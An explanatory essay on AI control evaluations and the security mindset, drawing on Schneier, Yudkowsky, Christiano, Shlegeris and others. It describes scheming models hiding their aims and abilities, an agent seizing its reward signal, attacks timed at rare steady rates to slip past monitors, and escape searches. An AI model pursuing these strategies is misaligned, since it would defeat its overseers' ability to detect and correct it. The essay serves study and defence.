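# AI control evaluations and the security mindset: can worst-case assumptions be tested and built on?

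## What the security mindset is and what red-team and blue-team tests of AI ask

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies safeguards meant to hold even when an AI model works against them. Its main test is the control evaluation, in which some researchers play a model trying to cause harm and others supply the measures meant to stop it. The method, much of its vocabulary and the outlook behind them come from computer security. That outlook, called the security mindset, is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail and which assumptions its safety depends on.

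Fear of one-shot stakes gives many AI safety researchers a particular reason to take up that habit. When stakes are one-shot, nobody can undo the first serious failure or learn from it, so a flaw that survives until deployment may be fatal. It therefore makes sense to attack every proposal as hard as possible beforehand. But attacking proposals does not by itself create a safeguard. Companies already run AI models as agents on real work, and someone has to build protections for that work, judge how good they are and decide when to rely on them.

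### From SmartWater to AI

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave the best-known statement of the idea in *The Security Mindset* (2008). One of the essay's examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier linked to a particular owner, who paints it on valuables as proof of ownership. Schneier's first thought was that he would do better to paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police. The liquid works as designed in both cases, but Schneier's scheme violates the assumption that only the rightful owner would apply it, which the designers may never have put into words.

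Schneier's other examples have the same form. A toy company mails live ants to whatever address a customer writes on a card, so a customer can have ants sent to anyone. A student in a security course at the University of Washington picked up her car after a service by giving the attendant her last name, and wondered who else could pick it up that way. Schneier suspects this way of looking at the world is far harder to teach than technical knowledge such as cryptography. He says it does not come naturally to engineers, who think about how to make things work.

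In the comments below the essay, several readers objected to that last point, saying that good engineers think about failure all the time. One described choosing a weaker bolt so that it would break before an expensive casting did. Another reader drew what is probably the better distinction: engineers mostly plan for failures with unintelligent causes, such as floods or lightning strikes, whereas security specialists plan for an intelligent party that looks for the weak point.

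Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this habit to AI for roughly this reason in *AI safety mindset*, a wiki article last updated in 2017. He grants that an AI system is not an adversary if everything goes right, but calls that a large "if". His central example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent to do what they wanted. Nick Hay, then Hutter's student, pointed out that the agent could collect more reward by seizing the signal from them. The agent, like SmartWater, would be working as specified, but its specification relies on an assumption about who controls the signal.

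Yudkowsky also explains that an opponent makes the work harder in principle, because a security engineer has to find a design that withstands every attack the opponent can make, whereas a bridge engineer has to find one that stands up. Past failures by attackers are only probabilistic evidence that the next attack will fail too. He concludes that researchers should presume every new scheme is flawed, including their own, until it has survived sustained attack.

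Mistakes matter more when there is only one chance to succeed. *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contrasts the "first critical try" at building very powerful AI with ordinary science, which usually allows unlimited retries. A later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, opens with the Viking 1 Mars lander, which no technician could reach for repairs after its launch in August 1975.

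Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks this argument often conflates the claim that people must get the critical try right with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. A comment on *Irretrievability* quotes his reply that the first claim does not imply the second. He expects to learn a great deal from those earlier experiments and failures. Anyone who runs safety tests on today's models has to agree with him at least in part, since such tests are worth running only if their results carry over to the critical try.

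### Threat models and the two teams

A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what it wants and what it can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) covers a related problem, inputs crafted to make a machine learning system err. It asks for explicit assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats this as a matter of scientific method. Without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, because an attacker with no limits could corrupt the system's internal parameters.

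Their guiding rule is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender can keep small secrets, such as encryption keys, if they are easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract them. Critics must also keep to the limits of what the defence claims. If a defence claims to withstand changes to an image up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be useful research, but it does not break the defence.

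Carlini and colleagues also show why ordinary testing is a poor substitute for attack. Take a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up even one failure, so the system will look the same as one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it quickly. They write the quantity of interest as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

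Here *x* is an ordinary input and *y* its correct answer, *x′* is an altered input within a distance ε of the original, *f* is the model, and *L* measures how badly the model errs. An average-case test leaves out the "max" and takes the mean error over a sample. Finding the worst case requires searching every alteration that the threat model permits. Testers usually can't complete that search, so they use the best attack they can devise instead. The strongest attack they find therefore shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but not that nothing worse exists.

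The quality of the attackers matters a great deal in a security test, and testers often divide the work between two teams. The red team is the people or models that play the adversary, and the blue team is the people who design and run the safety measures under attack. In its glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes the red team's purpose as demonstrating both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. The entry also provides for a neutral white team to referee.

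Dividing the work between two teams also has a psychological advantage, because nobody has to switch between building a defence and attacking it. Carlini and colleagues want researchers who have spent months on a defence to change their frame of mind completely and try to show that it is ineffective, which is a lot to ask. In a comment under Schneier's essay signed Emmett Shear, a programmer who builds and secures his company's software says he cannot do both on the same day.

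### Whether a model would, and whether it could

The adversary in most control evaluations is a scheming model. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". A model is aligned if its aims match those its developers intended.

Researchers can ask whether such a model is inclined to misbehave, and whether it could do serious damage if it tried. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research studied the first question in the work just named. They placed leading models in controlled tests, looked for signs of hidden misalignment, and found behaviour consistent with scheming. *SchemeArena* (2026) examines both questions separately in a single set of experiments on five models from 2024 and 2025. It studies the conditions under which an agent schemes unprompted, and what allows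 an agent to scheme successfully once it has been told how.

In a control evaluation, researchers assume that a model is trying to cause harm and test whether the safeguards hold. The red team acts on that assumption as well as it can, and the blue team provides the safeguards. A good result applies only to the model and safeguards tested, and doesn't show that the model wouldn't try to cause harm.

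The chance of harm from scheming is the chance that a model tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The first number is hard to estimate because a model that hides its aims may behave well in any test of its inclinations, so a clean result does not distinguish a harmless model from a deceptive one. Control researchers therefore make the worst-case assumption that the model will try, which sets the first number to one, and they measure the second. They do not assume the worst about the model's skill, because a red team with unlimited powers would win every time and nobody would learn anything about the safeguards.

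FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, makes the same point in its conference report *ControlConf 2026* (2026). It considers the shift from a question about alignment to one about capabilities the most valuable feature of the approach, because experiments can settle questions about capabilities more easily. That is plausible, but it depends on the red team getting the best attack the model is capable of. A weak attack makes the second number misleadingly small.

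### The field in 2026

Control research has grown quickly from a small base. According to FAR.AI, the field in early 2025 consisted of scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In April 2026, 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists attended the second annual ControlConf, held in Berkeley by FAR.AI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit research group. The organisers had argued in *Announcing ControlConf 2026* that AI agents had improved so much since the first conference in February 2025 that the safety of real deployments would soon depend on control techniques.

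Companies have begun to use such measures on their own systems. *ControlConf 2026* records that OpenAI was monitoring the traffic of its internal coding agents and had by then seen other kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming. Anthropic had released a mode of its programming tool Claude Code in which a model decides whether to permit each action, so the user does not have to approve every command. Anthropic and Meta had included sabotage evaluations in recent system cards, the documents companies publish to describe a model and its testing. These evaluations test whether an agent can complete a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one without being detected.

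Outside evaluation had also started. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with substantial access to staff and infrastructure.

This is a co-host's description of its own field, and some of its examples fit less well than others. The Claude Code mode, for instance, spares users a stream of permission requests, which would be useful even if no model were scheming. Adoption is also weak evidence that a technique is strong. One hypothesis raised at the conference was that safety is limited less by a shortage of techniques than by companies' unwillingness to give up capability for it. The keynote speakers also nearly agreed that most of the risk is still to come. If so, much of what control researchers build and test on current models will have to work under conditions that do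 not yet exist.

### Credit for breaking, credit for building

This growth has come with a complaint that people in AI safety gain more standing by finding flaws in proposals than by making proposals. The complaint has some basis in what prominent figures have asked for. Yudkowsky describes strong candidates for AI safety jobs as people who can pinpoint flaws in proposals, and advises anyone who meets a self-declared expert to ask what that person has broken. But he adds that the critic should preferably be able to demonstrate the flaw decisively, in a domain well-defined enough to allow it.

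A sharper version comes from lc (2023), a pseudonymous writer with a background in computer security, in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. lc argues that a critic benefits from listing everything that might go wrong and waiting, because people forget the warnings that come to nothing and remember the ones that come true. Beginners in particular can write attacks that sound convincing and "almost" work, because they poorly understand what the defenders have already done. The security field's remedy was a rude slogan that amounts to "proof of concept, or go away". A person who argues that a system has a flaw earns no status, however persuasive the argument, until somebody has made the system fail, even if only in a toy program.

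The essay illustrates the remedy with an imagined conversation about an early network program. A critic has a vague worry about the programming language it uses, and the developer demands a demonstration. The critic spends eight weeks building one, learns in the process that the original idea of the problem was wrong, and returns with a working attack that points to a useful defence. A cleverer attack still breaks the program later, so lc does not present the method as complete. A commenter on the essay noted that the method has a further limit for AI, because nobody should want a working demonstration of a misaligned superintelligence.

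Supporters can argue that control evaluations get around that limit. The red team has to produce a working attack, in a setting where success hurts no one, and gets no credit for a vague warning. When the blue team's measures hold, the result counts in its favour, which seldom happens in a purely critical culture. It is unclear whether this changes what researchers choose to work on, because there is little evidence on research culture.

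There are four competing views of these tests. The first, associated with Yudkowsky, is that safety needs a sound argument before it needs tests, and that blocking attacks one at a time is only "ordinary paranoia". In *Security Mindset*, the wiki editor abramdemski summarises this demand as a positive case for security that rests on few assumptions, each very certain. The second view, held by control researchers, is that one can assume the worst about a model's aims and measure what follows. The third is that worst-case assumptions mislead research by treating AI as more hostile than the evidence warrants. The fourth is that the tests guard against the wrong failure, because disaster is more likely to come from something other than the scheming model they are built around. People who hold these views disagree about whether a red team can stand in for a hostile AI model, how cautious the resulting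 risk estimates can be, and whether looking for flaws crowds out building.

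## The view that safety needs an argument before it needs tests

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the designers of an AI system should first be able to explain why it is safe, in an argument short enough to check, and then use attacks to look for mistakes in that argument. He wants people to attack safety proposals, but he does not think failed attacks are enough to show that a system is safe. He makes this case most fully in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2017. Its characters are Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky.

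### Rare failures and the password file

Amber asks why security needs to be a separate subject, since programmers already try to stop their programs from misbehaving. Coral replies with an extreme example of a failure too rare for random testing to find. A program accepts one kilobyte of input, which is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2400. Suppose 10^100 of these make the program do something its designer did not intend. A random input has about one chance in 10^2300 of being one of them. Even at a billion random inputs per second, the program would run without trouble until the end of the universe, unless somebody who understood it deliberately worked out a bad input.

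Amber takes this to mean that the programmer is in a battle of wits. Coral says that is almost right, but that the danger comes from anything that selects strongly for unusual outcomes, whether or not it is an enemy. That would include an AI searching through a vast number of plans for the one that best serves its goal. If the program has no bad inputs at all, it doesn't matter how clever the searcher is.

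Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each of them. The harder one is looking for mistakes in one's own assumptions and, where possible, designing the system so that it doesn't depend on those assumptions.

His main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that somebody will read the file, and moves it to a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it as well. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker may be able to steal the key or trick the computer into using it. Coral's solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the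 result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file finds nothing that the computer will accept as a password.

Coral would still restrict access to the file, in case the hash function has an unknown weakness, but security no longer depends mainly on nobody reading it. Even this textbook example of removing an assumption leaves others in place, as a former security consultant who posts as daozaich pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. The user's browser usually sends the password itself to the website, so a fake website can collect it. Some protocols let users prove they know the password without sending it, but daozaich complains that nobody uses them.

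Amber's instinct is to add more protection of the same kind, so Coral asks her about hiding seven keys in seven places. Amber feels this is silly but can't say why. It is silly because the seven defences are not independent. An attacker who has obtained the first two keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the same method will yield the other five.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each key separately, and a chance *c* of finding a single flaw that exposes the whole disk. With *n* keys, the chance of getting all of them is

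$$P = c + (1-c)\times 0.1^{\,n}$$

If *c* is 5%, two keys leave a risk of 5.95% and seven keys a risk of just over 5%. A calculation that ignored the shared flaw would put the risk for seven keys at one in ten million. The extra hiding places also need more code, which can contain bugs. If those bugs raise *c* from 5% to 6%, seven keys are worse than two. AI safety measures can also share weaknesses, and multiplying their separate failure rates then greatly underestimates the total risk.

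### A short safety story

Coral thinks a system's security rests on a story about why the system is safe, and she wants that story to contain as few assumptions as possible. She accepts a second line of defence if it does not make the system harder to understand, but she wants one main defence that should hold by itself. Someone who knows no cryptography might apply twenty homemade codes in a row, trusting that an attacker could not break them all, but an intern at the US National Security Agency would do so in an afternoon. She also grants that a shorter story is not always better, since two true assumptions are better than one false one.

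To find the assumptions, Coral suggests writing the story down in neutral, factual language. She would replace "Nobody can guess the password", which only describes the attacker failing, with the beliefs that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, making it as hard to guess as a random choice among 2^50 possibilities, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The second belief also needs support, so she breaks it down into the assumptions that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker gives up within a month, and that there are fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections.

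The arithmetic is correct. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 300,000 connections making one guess a second would produce roughly 780 billion guesses. Even a trillion guesses would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a given password. Anyone can now dispute a particular number, or decide that one in a thousand is too high for what the password protects.

Yudkowsky would like to do the same for advanced AI. He wants to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with factual statements about which neural networks a training process can produce and what those networks would do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) His sample statement leaves its loss function L, subspace Q and properties P unspecified, and he admits that it still contains too much wishful language. This is the weakest part of his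 case. People can check the factual statements in the password example, but for AI he describes only the form such statements would take. Nobody has written them, so a company that has to decide this year how to run its AI agents cannot use them.

### Why a red-team test looks like a contest of cleverness

Companies that send automated email often give a made-up reply address at donotreply.com. Someone registered that domain and received the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The senders could have tried to predict what might arrive there, but avoiding an address they did not control would have protected them even if they had predicted none of it. Yudkowsky, who takes the example from a security blog, concludes that a design should not depend on its designer's cleverness.

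He applies this to AI that improves itself. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to gain power very fast overnight, he answered that programmers should not have to guess. They should have the system measure its own improvement and stop after a set amount until a person has checked it. Similarly, he prefers a list of methods the operators have approved to a list of those they have banned, because a ban covers only the methods somebody thought of.

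This leads to his strictest rule, that an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something. If a system is looking for a way to escape and has not found one, its designers are already spending computing power on a search that works against them, and only the system's limitations are keeping them safe. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky turns the rule into the Omni Test: would this AI hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything? If so, he thinks its designers have built the wrong AI.

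The Omni Test is nearly the reverse of a control evaluation. Control researchers assume the model has hostile aims and measure what it can do, while Yudkowsky assumes it has unlimited ability and asks what its aims are. Both assume a worst case, but for different reasons. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has distinguished several reasons for doing so. In Yudkowsky's view, a design has already failed once the model is searching for a way to do harm, and a control evaluation starts from there. If the red team finds nothing, the blue team has outwitted that red team, but a different adversary may be cleverer.

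He illustrates the danger with a builder who protects a password in a fortress. Entering the room takes twelve keys, breaking through a wall sets off explosives, and the builder has proved mathematically that the program inside can only answer "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer gets the password anyway, by timing the answers. The program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with a correct first letter. The cryptographer can therefore find the letters one by one, which for a password of 20 lower-case letters reduces the search from about 2 × 10^28 possibilities to at most 520, each tried many times to average out network delays. The builder's proof was correct but did not cover the timing of the answers.

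A red team might well have caught this flaw, since timing attacks are a standard technique. Yudkowsky worries about attacks that no human knows. He distinguishes security that stops a little brother, security that stops a major government, and security that stops a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). He thinks the last is unobtainable and that we would hardly know if we had it. He would therefore rely first on an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, and treat any bunker around it as a backup.

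Computer security offers a partial counterexample in Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments so that an attacker who takes over one program does not get the rest. Coral insists in the second dialogue that a secure system needs every exposed part, and everything those parts touch, to be robust. A commenter there objected that Qubes mainly needs the software that separates the compartments to be correct. Another replied that information can still leak between compartments through timing, and that separation does not help when the flaw is in the program that handles the valuable data. Still, the designers of Qubes have a short safety story about parts they do not trust, and Yudkowsky's argument does not rule out a similar story about an AI model. Whoever wrote it would have to say what the separating layer is and why the model cannot get around it.

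### One critical try and the logistic success curve

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), the "first critical try" comes when a system is powerful enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems before then, but he doubts that it will still apply at that point. Developers have to train and test systems where failure is survivable, and the resulting safety then has to hold where a failure could kill everyone.

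Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect a gap. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked, so a problem may be absent from the weaker system, or may return after developers have suppressed it. An AI that understands its situation can also deliberately mislead the people watching it. Finally, a model cannot sincerely consider some choices, such as whether to overthrow its creators, until it expects to succeed, and he thinks that training against a toy version of that choice would produce patches that break later.

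Researchers can try to produce such problems early and study them, as red teams do when they play a hostile model. Yudkowsky says this would help to the extent that researchers foresee all the problems that will matter, reproduce them, and find solutions that also work on the real problems. He says doing all this "sounds possibly kinda hard".

One of Yudkowsky's examples has since become weaker support for his view. He used deliberate deception, where an AI changes its behaviour to look more aligned, to illustrate problems that would not appear naturally at safe levels of capability. But in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found signs of scheming in models that nobody regards as superintelligent. Yudkowsky could answer that this only faintly resembled the real problem. Even so, researchers have been able to study something like it while mistakes were still survivable, as Paul Christiano expected.

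Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, present the argument to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They separate the time before an AI is able to kill everyone from the time after. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among the book's critiques. The argument is open to the charge of being unfalsifiable because it discounts every safe test in advance, but part of it can be checked. If safety methods tend to break as models become more capable, the failures should show up between one generation of models and the next, well before any model is able to kill everyone.

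The second 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about how much a little extra safety work can achieve. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a prototype and a small pilot market. Coral says nobody can add security to a finished system, and that a careful project would take at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. Amber pleads that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be valuable.

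Coral answers that effort usually multiplies the odds of success and does not add percentage points. She puts the odds against Mr. Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. If tactful advice made success five times as likely, they would still be 200,000 to 1. The same fivefold improvement in the odds has very different effects depending on the starting point:

| Chance of success before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of success after |
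|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 1,000,000 | 5 to 1,000,000 | 0.0005% |
| 15% | 15 to 85 | 75 to 85 | 47% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 95 to 1 | 99% |

On a graph of the chance of success against the logarithm of the odds, these points lie on an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If an AI project is at the far left, a red team that finds and closes several holes will hardly change its chance of success. If the project is near the middle, the same work could be among the most useful things anyone does.

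The curve is arithmetic, so what it implies depends on where real projects fall on it, and Coral's million-to-one figure is a guess about a fictional company. A commenter on the second dialogue asked whether she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once, which is a fair question for someone who recommends doubting one's own assumptions. Another commenter asked why the company could not build an isolated copy of its system and pay people to break it. The only reply about paid attacks was that managers often refuse to pay for flaws they consider unimportant. That is a good reason to worry about managers, but it does not show that the attacks would be uninformative.

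### What software security learned from its failures

In *Security Mindset: Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2022), elspood, who has attacked and defended software for a living since 2000, largely agrees with Yudkowsky but gives failed fixes a larger part in finding the right one. Every year elspood tested the same organisation's website and reported the same flaw, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker types program code into a form and the site later runs it in somebody else's browser. Each time, the organisation added a more complicated filter to catch the latest attack. The proper fix was to convert all text entered by users when displaying it, so that a browser would never treat it as code.

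Listing forbidden inputs is ordinary paranoia in practice, and elspood calls such lists useless but advises making them anyway. The software industry took a long time and many bad fixes to understand what a correct fix looked like, and any further example might have supplied the insight. On this account, an argument for safety often comes from a long series of attacks, so it is hard to insist on having the argument first. But elspood fears that AI researchers will not get such a series, because the first real example could kill everyone. They will have to imagine their examples or stage them, and staging them is much of what a red team does.

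elspood asked development teams to write three "abuser stories" for each new feature, describing how somebody might misuse it. The best predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was whether its leaders rewarded security, and one company threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a defect as closed without fixing it. After years of looking for ways to make whole classes of mistakes impossible, elspood had found workable ones for roughly 80% of web application vulnerabilities. Complete proof is not achievable for software in general, and elspood doubts that more than a few substantial programs could survive a year of million-dollar rewards for finding flaws. elspood still recommends such rewards for AI safety, and says that if nobody claims a very large one, that is some evidence that the problem is absent. Yudkowsky's argument limits the strength of such evidence but does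 not rule it out.

### Talent, tolerable losses and the Mossad

Coral says that security mindset is "not entirely effable" and that many people may never acquire the deeper half of it. John_Maxwell, a commenter who had recently taken a computer security class, thought the evidence for this was weak and that believing it might discourage people from learning. Exam scores in the class had a single peak, whereas a skill that people either have or lack might produce two. He also thought most companies had so little ordinary paranoia that they didn't need a theory of anything deeper. At one firm where he had worked, an attack succeeded because an engineer had used the standard print function instead of the special safe version the firm required, and nobody had searched the code for other cases.

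The exam scores prove little, since an exam can test knowledge without testing this skill. But a commenter who defended the second dialogue conceded that Yudkowsky had offered little evidence, and said Yudkowsky had meant to raise the possibility, not prove it. Coral herself says that talent benefits greatly from training. One commenter described a medical equipment company that made a loyal developer its head of security and sent him to courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real experts. elspood found the mindset hard to teach to most engineers, but also found that just one or two people who had it greatly improved a team's chances.

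Yudkowsky's case can hold even if the skill is rare, because one person can invent the hash and everybody else can copy it. Rarity is a bigger problem when the system is new and there is nothing to copy. Coral says that people who lack the skill struggle to tell who has it. If that is true, they will also struggle to tell a sound safety story from one that merely sounds good. A working attack can settle some disputes about safety for people who could not have judged the argument.

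A commenter who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy raised a different objection by pointing out that banks lose money to fraud every year, take moderate precautions and stay in business. Security experts would like banks to do much more, but the banks are not obviously making a mistake. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance, defends the general point in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*.

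Another commenter replied that several small security holes should make a bank less sure that its losses will stay small. elspood notes that the retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. Customers and other victims often bear much of the cost of a breach, so a company may tolerate more risk than is sensible for society as a whole.

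Coral agrees with the banks about losses that are limited and repayable. She asks whether the drones carry only a small part of the company's cash, whether the company could reimburse every customer for a bad day, and whether daily paper records would reveal a problem in time. If so, the company could reasonably fix flaws as they appeared. Plenty of harm from today's AI agents, such as a deleted file or a mistaken purchase, is also limited and repayable, so the banks' approach is sensible there. It fails for one-shot stakes, where no one would survive to be reimbursed.

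In *This World of Ours* (2014), James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, makes fun of this whole habit of mind. He complains that the threat models in security papers contain villains with "fantastic (yet oddly constrained) powers". In reality, he says, a good password and some care with email will probably be enough unless your adversary is the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. In that case, he jokes, you are going to die, and his table of remedies suggests magical amulets or moving into a submarine.

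The joke about constrained powers applies rather well to the hostile but limited model in a control evaluation. Yudkowsky would mostly accept the joke about the Mossad. He too thinks the defenders lose if the adversary is a superintelligence, and he advises never creating that adversary.

But many adversaries fall between a careless spammer and an unbeatable spy agency. When Bruce Schneier quoted the passage in Schneier on Security's *Mickens on Security* (2015), a reader named Evan gave three reasons for resisting even an opponent who will sometimes win. Making intelligence agencies work for data discourages their employees from misusing it. Their techniques also spread to criminals, so opponents other than the Mossad become more capable. And private companies increasingly hold data that governments want, so more people become targets. Another reader added that encryption can force an agency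 to give up mass surveillance and pick its targets, even if it can still break into any of them. AI models also differ widely in ability, and a safeguard that would fail against a superintelligence may stop a model that is only somewhat better than its overseers at a few tasks.

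## The view that the worst case can be assumed and measured

Control researchers work on models that are dangerous and useful but still have limits. They think a company can run such a model safely without first establishing that its aims are good. They assume the worst about what they cannot test, above all those aims, and measure the rest. They do not expect to contain a superintelligence. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research is a leading advocate of this approach. Before adopting it, he tried to work out when it makes sense to assume the worst.

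### Six reasons to assume the worst

Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* in 2021 because he thought people in AI safety, including himself, had several reasons for assuming the worst and kept confusing them.

His own mistake was to confuse facing an adversary with choosing from a range of mostly bad outcomes. Suppose ten clever people check a hostile AI's plans for hidden traps. Even if harmful plans are a tiny share of all possible plans, the AI will probably come up with a trap that all ten miss, because it is looking for one. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky is basically right about such cases, and that blocking only some of the AI's routes achieves little. Training, by contrast, produces one model out of a vast range of possible models, many of which may be hostile, but the process does not search for a hostile one. The risk therefore depends on how common hostile models are.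 If half the models that training might produce are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

People can also assume the worst without expecting it. Shlegeris gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key. Its inventors assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. Shlegeris imagines a cryptographer who agrees that usually nobody is listening, but keeps the assumption because it is simple and because a method that defeats a constant eavesdropper will also defeat an occasional one. If no such method exists, the cryptographer learns that people need another way to keep eavesdroppers out.

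Another reason is to put effort where it does the most good. On Yudkowsky's logistic curve, the same small improvement in the odds raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Somebody who expects things to go well should therefore prepare for a world that is worse than expected, while somebody who expects disaster should work on one that is better than expected.

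Small risks can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will become a data labeler and poison an AI's training data, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5%. Finally, he credits Ryan Greenblatt with observing that people are generally too optimistic about their plans, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

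Mary Phuong, who commented on the essay, suggested separating reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to concentrate on the cases where they do, however likely you think those cases are. A hostile opponent is a reason to believe that things will go badly, while the cryptographer's reason is only a reason to concentrate on the bad cases.

The essay's list helps show what a control evaluation depends on, though one reader's review called the essay banal and said the list lacked a clear thread, and the planning fallacy gets only one sentence. Researchers assume the model is hostile for the same reason cryptographers assume an attacker. They need not believe it is hostile, because safeguards that stop a model that is always looking for a chance to attack should also stop one that rarely is. Since they are treating the model as an opponent, the red team has to search for the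 best attack.

Shlegeris's other reasons matter less. The planning fallacy is a good reason for a blue team to add a margin to its results, and the argument about effort can justify studying scheming even if it is unlikely. The argument about how common hostile models are among those that training might produce concerns whether this model is hostile, a question that control evaluations are designed to avoid.

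### From motives to abilities

A little probability theory shows what researchers gain by avoiding that question. A model is either hostile or not, and it can cause serious harm in either case, so

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{hostile})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{hostile}) + P(\text{not hostile})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{not hostile})$$

where the vertical bar means "given that the model is". The first product is the risk from hostility, and Shlegeris built his 2024 talk *AI Control* around it. Developers can reduce this risk by making hostility less likely or by making a hostile model less likely to succeed. Control researchers work on the latter, and a control evaluation estimates P(harm | hostile).

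Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is hostile and, according to the evaluation, a hostile model would cause serious harm 1% of the time. The risk from hostility is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. Someone who doesn't know how likely hostility is can still say that the risk is at most 1%, because P(hostile) cannot exceed 1. In this example, that bound is 20 times the actual risk.

The worst-case bound overstates the risk less as scheming becomes more likely. In his talk, Shlegeris put the chance of scheming at 20% for AIs that could speed up AI research tenfold, so the bound would be five times too high for them. He put it at 35% for AIs that could replace the best humans at every task, so the bound would be about three times too high. He gave 55% for AIs far beyond that level, but he does not think control would help with them at all.

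The bound also allows people to compare safeguards without agreeing about the model. Suppose a hostile model would succeed 4% of the time against design A and 1% of the time against design B:

| Chance that the model is hostile | Risk from hostility, design A | Risk from hostility, design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 100% (worst case) | 4% | 1% |

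Someone who thinks hostility is very unlikely and someone who thinks it is about 50% likely will disagree about whether either design is good enough, but both will agree that B cuts this risk to a quarter.

A control evaluation does not measure harm from a model that isn't hostile. In the 5% example, if such a model had a 0.1% chance of doing serious damage by mistake, that would add 0.095% to the total risk, nearly twice the risk from hostility.

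The bound also depends on the measurement being right. In Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who favour the method, guess that when an evaluation puts the risk from a scheming model below 1%, the true figure is probably more like 5% to 20%. The red team may have missed the best attack, or the model may have hidden some of its ability. With a 5% chance that the model is hostile, the overall risk would be between 0.25% and 1%. The worst-case bound, which assumes the model is hostile, would rise to between 5% and 20%.

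Supporters of this view favour it because abilities are easier to test than motives. If researchers suspect that a model is hiding an ability, they can train it on the task and see how well it performs. The training may fail to bring out a hidden skill or may teach the model a new one, but researchers at least know what experiment to run.

In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris explains that researchers assume the model has several skills that are hard to test for. One is the ability to attack at a very low, steady rate, such as once in 10,000 opportunities. Researchers could probably train a model to do this, but success would not show whether the model could do it before the training, so they assume that it could.

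They then measure how well the model carries out a plan the red team made for it. The red team can spend as long as it likes on the plan and can study the kind of work the model will be given. It cannot see the particular cases in the test, so the model has to adapt the plan to those cases itself.

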